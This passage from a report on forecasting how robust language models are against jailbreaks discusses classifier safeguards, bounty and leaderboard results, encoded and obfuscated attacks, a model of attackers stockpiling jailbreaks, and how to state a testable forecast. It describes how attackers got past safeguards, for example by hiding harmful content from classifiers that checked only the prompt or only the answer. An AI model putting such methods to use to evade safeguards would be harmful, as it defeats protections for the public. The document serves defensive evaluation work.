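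CIFAR-10 is only loosely related to the jailbreak problem. An image classifier doesn't refuse anything, and the attacker can make only slight changes to the image. The benchmark also tracks the best published defence, whereas a company worried about jailbreaks needs to know how robust one particular model is. The forecast was easy to score because everyone had agreed on the benchmark and the date in advance.

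### Few other forecasts can be scored

Forecasts of AI progress by a specific date have become common, but they are mostly about capability. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI and two other groups, scored a survey about 2025 whose benchmark questions were all about capability. A forecasting tournament among AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, which Steinhardt discussed in his second review, also asked about capability benchmarks, MATH and MMLU.

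Researchers who study jailbreaks have mostly tested their forecasts on results they already had or could soon collect. Hughes and colleagues did this with larger attack budgets, and Panfilov and colleagues did it with closed models. These tests have measured results, which predictions about future models usually lack. They are also easier to pass than a dated public forecast, because a researcher can try several methods and report the one that worked.

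Zhu and colleagues expect future models to keep more of their capabilities when jailbroken, but this prediction has not been tested yet. Anyone with access to the same 28 jailbreaks could test it on the next Claude model, although the average loss is already only 7.7%, which leaves little room for improvement. The loss for Opus 4.6 ranged from about 0% to 25% depending on the questions, so the harder question sets would be a more informative test.

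Davies expects attacks to become more complex wherever determined attackers face improving defences. He does not say how to measure complexity, and whether he was right could depend on the measure. If it is the expertise needed to invent an attack, he was right within three months, because Boundary Point Jailbreaking took considerable expertise. If it is how much trouble the attack causes the target model, Boundary Point Jailbreaking is among the simplest attacks in Zhu and colleagues' collection.

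## What breaks a forecast, and how to state one

A forecast that gives a figure and a date can still fail, often for reasons largely unrelated to how well the curve fits. Evaluators can look for signs of most of these failures.

### Better safeguards around the same model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic built to guard its models. A language model wrote their training examples from a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it. The researchers trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, among other things. This should raise the recognition limit for coded requests without changing the guarded model's ability to read them.

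The guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On a chart of attack success against capability, the two would have the same capability score but very different attack success. Suppose every attempt that wasn't refused succeeded. Then, with the slope that Panfilov and colleagues used for human attackers, a model would have to go from 50% to 94% on MMLU-Pro to gain as much protection as the classifiers gave. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and led to refusals on an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

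An earlier prototype, which refused harmless requests much more often, also withstood attacks by people. Anthropic invited 405 participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. No curve fitted to the model's behaviour would have predicted one apparent success, which came from a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

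A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers could get past this design by hiding harmful content from classifiers that checked only the prompt or only the answer. Anthropic's newer classifiers check the prompt and answer together. The latest versions also run a lightweight screen on every conversation and send only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

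Testers in a bounty programme attacked four designs. In the table, a jailbreak is a high-risk find if it got at least six of eight test questions answered in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Model it guarded | Attempts | High-risk finds | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (2025 design) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
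| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, the first using the model's internal activity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The guarded models got newer as the classifiers got better, so a forecaster could easily mistake the effect of better classifiers for an effect of model capability. Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of guarded model made little difference, because the 2025 work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

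The improvement is also less certain than it looks from the counts. At the 2025 design's rate, we would expect 3.7 finds in 198,000 attempts, and there would be about a 12% chance of one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage design, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

An evaluator can detect a change like this by retesting an old model whenever a new one comes out. If the old model's weights are the same but its curve has moved, the safeguards around it have probably changed. The refusal rate on harmless requests is a poor indicator of such a change, because the newest design refused less ordinary traffic than the 2025 one while apparently stopping more attacks. The evaluator should also read the release documents, because a developer may add safeguards only to its new model, and retesting the old one would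 miss them.

### Similar capability, different developers

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 shows how much leading models can differ in robustness. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the full method. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and randomly combined them into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester put together another 500. The 360 harmful requests covered five areas: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber.

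Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers first tested each attack on eight requests per area. They moved on to a larger set only if the attack worked on at least half of those eight. They called an attack universal if it eventually worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in an area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
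|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, the true share of universal attacks could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and finding one at that rate would cost roughly $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the results "a floor" and cautions that they don't show a model is secure.

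The results depend heavily on who builds the attacks. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-built ones. The cost of a jailbreak also depends on how it is calculated. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement gives $24, which seems to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report gives $206 for an attacker who wants one reliable jailbreak and screens candidates cheaply first, and $954 without the screening. All three figures assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. The order of the models stays the same, but a forecast of "the cost to jailbreak" would mean little without the formula.

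Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which are often the most effective against well-defended models. They also used at most one encoding or similar transformation per attack, because stacking them tended to produce prompts the models could not parse. Their results therefore don't show how Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would respond to harder encodings. They did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

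Their judge missed 23.6% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. At a 33% miss rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. These misses may partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. They can't fully explain it, because ten of the expert-built attacks on the older Grok 4.3 passed in biology.

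The gap between the two pairs of models still doesn't look like an accident, and capability is unlikely to explain it. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a company that sells security products, reported that the latest flagship models had average performance scores between roughly 38% and 53%. But their security scores, on a separate scale where higher is better, ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5.

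If developers are the main source of variation, one company's models will mostly lie above the fitted line and another's mostly below it, much as the early Llama models differed from the rest in Panfilov and colleagues' data. An evaluator can measure this effect by leaving out all of one developer's models, fitting the line to the rest, and predicting the ones left out. If those predictions are poor, the forecast should cover only developers already in the data.

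A developer's previous model is a better guide to how robust its next one will be, but still not a reliable one. In FAR.AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks, and neither did their successors. Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 both had many, but experts' attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four areas stayed similar or rose. Grok later rose in the rankings. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* lists Grok 4.7 High in third place with a score of 93.31, compared with 16.25 for Grok 4.3.

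### Attacks that the difficulty scale misses

No scale based on how hard a request is to follow covers an automated attack like the one Zhu and colleagues ran against classifiers, which barely reduced the target's capability. When an attack has a high success rate and the target loses almost no accuracy on harmless questions, evaluators need a separate forecast for that kind of attack, probably in terms of the attacker's time or money.

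Attacks that disguise the request can also succeed at different rates from other kinds. *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) compared ten families of prompt injection, which is text meant to make an application ignore its instructions. Obfuscation, the family that includes codes, succeeded 76% of the time against the strongest defence, compared with an average of 36% across all ten families. The paper also gives an average of about 30% for a "GPT-4 class" model, but it describes no separate experiment for that model and repeats the earlier figures for individual families.

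These numbers are weak evidence about language models, because the defences were sets of filtering rules in a simulated email assistant. An attack counted as a success if it got past the filter, even if it was written in a code too hard for any model to follow. Each family had only 25 prompts, so the 95% interval for the 76% is 57% to 89%. Wang's most alarming figure, 97.6% for obfuscation combined with emotional pressure, came from a formula with an assumed bonus for combining them. Without the bonus it would be 87%.

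The study illustrates how the ranking of attacks can change. Role play had the second-highest success rate against a simple keyword filter and the lowest against the strongest defence. Wei and colleagues' results on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 showed a similar shift between role play and an encoding. If the ranking changes from one model to the next, an average over all attacks depends mostly on which ones the evaluator happened to include, so it is safer to fit each attack family separately.

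### Attacks that nobody has published

Evaluators mostly work with attacks that someone has revealed. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that the strongest attacks may not be among them. Using a jailbreak makes the developer more likely to find and fix it, and a later model could do more for the attacker, so the attacker may benefit from waiting.

The essay makes this precise with a small model. Suppose the chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, and its value grows by one unit each time AI capability doubles, which takes *τ* months. If using it today is worth 1 unit, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

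2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*),

and the best time to wait is *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or zero if that is negative. The essay takes *τ* to be 4.3 months, from METR's time horizons. Waiting then pays if *h* is longer than about three months. If *h* is a year, the attacker should wait 13 months. By then the jailbreak has only a 47% chance of working, but its expected value has almost doubled.

The argument is plausible, but the essay has no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks. It points to software vulnerabilities, which by one estimate survive a median of about five years before discovery. The model also assumes an attacker has to choose between using a jailbreak now and saving it for later. Someone who can use a jailbreak quietly without losing it has much less reason to wait. There is also little reason to wait if the developer doesn't fix known jailbreaks, as seems to have happened with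 DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Published attacks can also mislead because developers may already have fixed them. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly for this reason, so they kept the idea behind each technique and wrote their own version. F5's *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails* compares guardrails' performance on public prompts and on new, private ones, and suggests that developers may be fitting the guardrails too closely to public data. A trend measured with old public prompts could therefore show how quickly developers fix known attacks, even if new attacks of the same kind work as well as ever.

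An evaluator can check for this by running a public attack alongside a newly written version at the same difficulty. If the new version succeeds much more often, the apparent robustness comes partly from patching. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Attacks that generate a new random code for every attempt also have some protection, although a classifier trained to block coded conversations in general could still stop them. Withheld attacks are harder to detect, since an evaluator can't test an attack that nobody has revealed. The best an evaluator can do is commission private attacks and treat the highest success rate found as a lower bound.

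### Forecasting what happens if nothing changes

Forecasters can answer much of this by predicting what will happen if the safeguards stay as they are, rather than what the developer will do. The developer can then decide whether that outcome is acceptable. If the developer improves the safeguards because of the forecast, the forecast was useful even though its condition never came true.

It is sometimes realistic to assume that safeguards will stay unchanged. A forecast based on that assumption would have been right about the old jailbreak that *Security Stress Test* tried on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

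A forecaster can excuse almost any miss in a conditional forecast by saying that the safeguards must have changed, so the forecaster has to state in advance how to check the condition. A developer can also create the condition by testing its new model privately behind the old classifiers before switching to better ones. The developer can't hold everything constant, because refusal training is part of the new model, but it can use the same training recipe as before and record any additions.

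Product decisions can also break a forecast. If a developer makes reasoning mandatory, for example, a forecast based on models with reasoning off no longer applies.

### Writing a forecast that could turn out wrong

The company and numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has measured the robustness of five of Company X's models and wants to forecast how robust the next one will be. A bad forecast would be "Coded jailbreaks will work about 40% of the time on next year's models." The table compares it with a better one.

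| | Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Next year's models | The first general-purpose model that Company X releases in 2027, if it scores between 88% and 92% on MMLU-Pro |
| Difficulty | "Coded" | A new random letter code for each attempt, with 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 letters replaced |
| Attack budget | Missing | 10 attempts at each of 100 private requests, at every setting |
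| Judge | Missing | A named model flags possible successes, and two people must confirm that an answer is relevant and harmful |
| Safeguards | Missing | The same classifiers and thresholds as on the company's current model, and no new refusal training on coded text |
| Forecast | About 40% | Peak success of 40%, with a 95% prediction interval of 21% to 62% |
| Result that would refute it | Missing | Peak success below 21% or above 62%, if the safeguard assumption holds |

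The interval is wide because it comes from only five models and includes the sampling error from testing 100 requests. To check the safeguard assumption, the evaluator retests the current model in the same week as the new one. If the current model's peak has moved by more than 15 points since the original test, the forecast is void. Company X also has to confirm that it hasn't given the new model any extra safeguards. If it has, or if the new model's MMLU-Pro score is outside the range, the forecast is also void, and the evaluator should record it as void, not as a success.

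Nobody could refute the bad version of the forecast. If the next model gave harmful answers to 5% of requests, the forecaster could say that a harder code would have worked, and if it gave them to 90%, the forecaster could attribute that to the number of attempts. The forecast might justify keeping coded attacks in the company's test plan, but not much spending.

The better version could help Company X decide whether to fund classifier work. Suppose the company will accept a peak success rate of at most 5% at this budget. The whole interval is above 5%, so the company should start improving its safeguards before the new model is ready, even though the forecast is imprecise. If the company would accept 30%, the interval would include both acceptable and unacceptable results, and it would make more sense to test an early version of the model before committing the money.

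The forecast can also help the company plan its tests. If the fitted limits put the peak at 16 or 20 letters, testers can start there and add settings on either side. They should still run the full range before scoring the forecast, in case the peak is elsewhere.

Using the same forecast to decide whether to publish the model's weights would be a mistake, because users with the weights could run the model without the safeguards the forecast assumes. The company also could not use it to compare itself with a rival, since all five models in the fit are its own.

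The forecast also doesn't measure how serious a successful attack would be. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, described how staff at the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. A few answers like these may matter more than a high success rate on milder requests. A company worried about them could add a severity threshold to the judge's instructions. It could base the threshold on the rating system proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system grades a jailbreak by its scope, how easy it is to deploy and the capability an attacker gains.

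Company X also has to weigh attack success against usefulness. It could bring peak attack success to zero by blocking all coded text, including harmless puzzles and programming questions. Artificial Analysis counts answers to harmless requests in its safety index because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the highest score. If Company X sets a target for peak attack success, it should also set a limit on refusals of harmless requests.

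Finally, Company X should base its release decision on a test of the finished model with the safeguards it will have at release, rather than on the forecast, because by then it can run that test.
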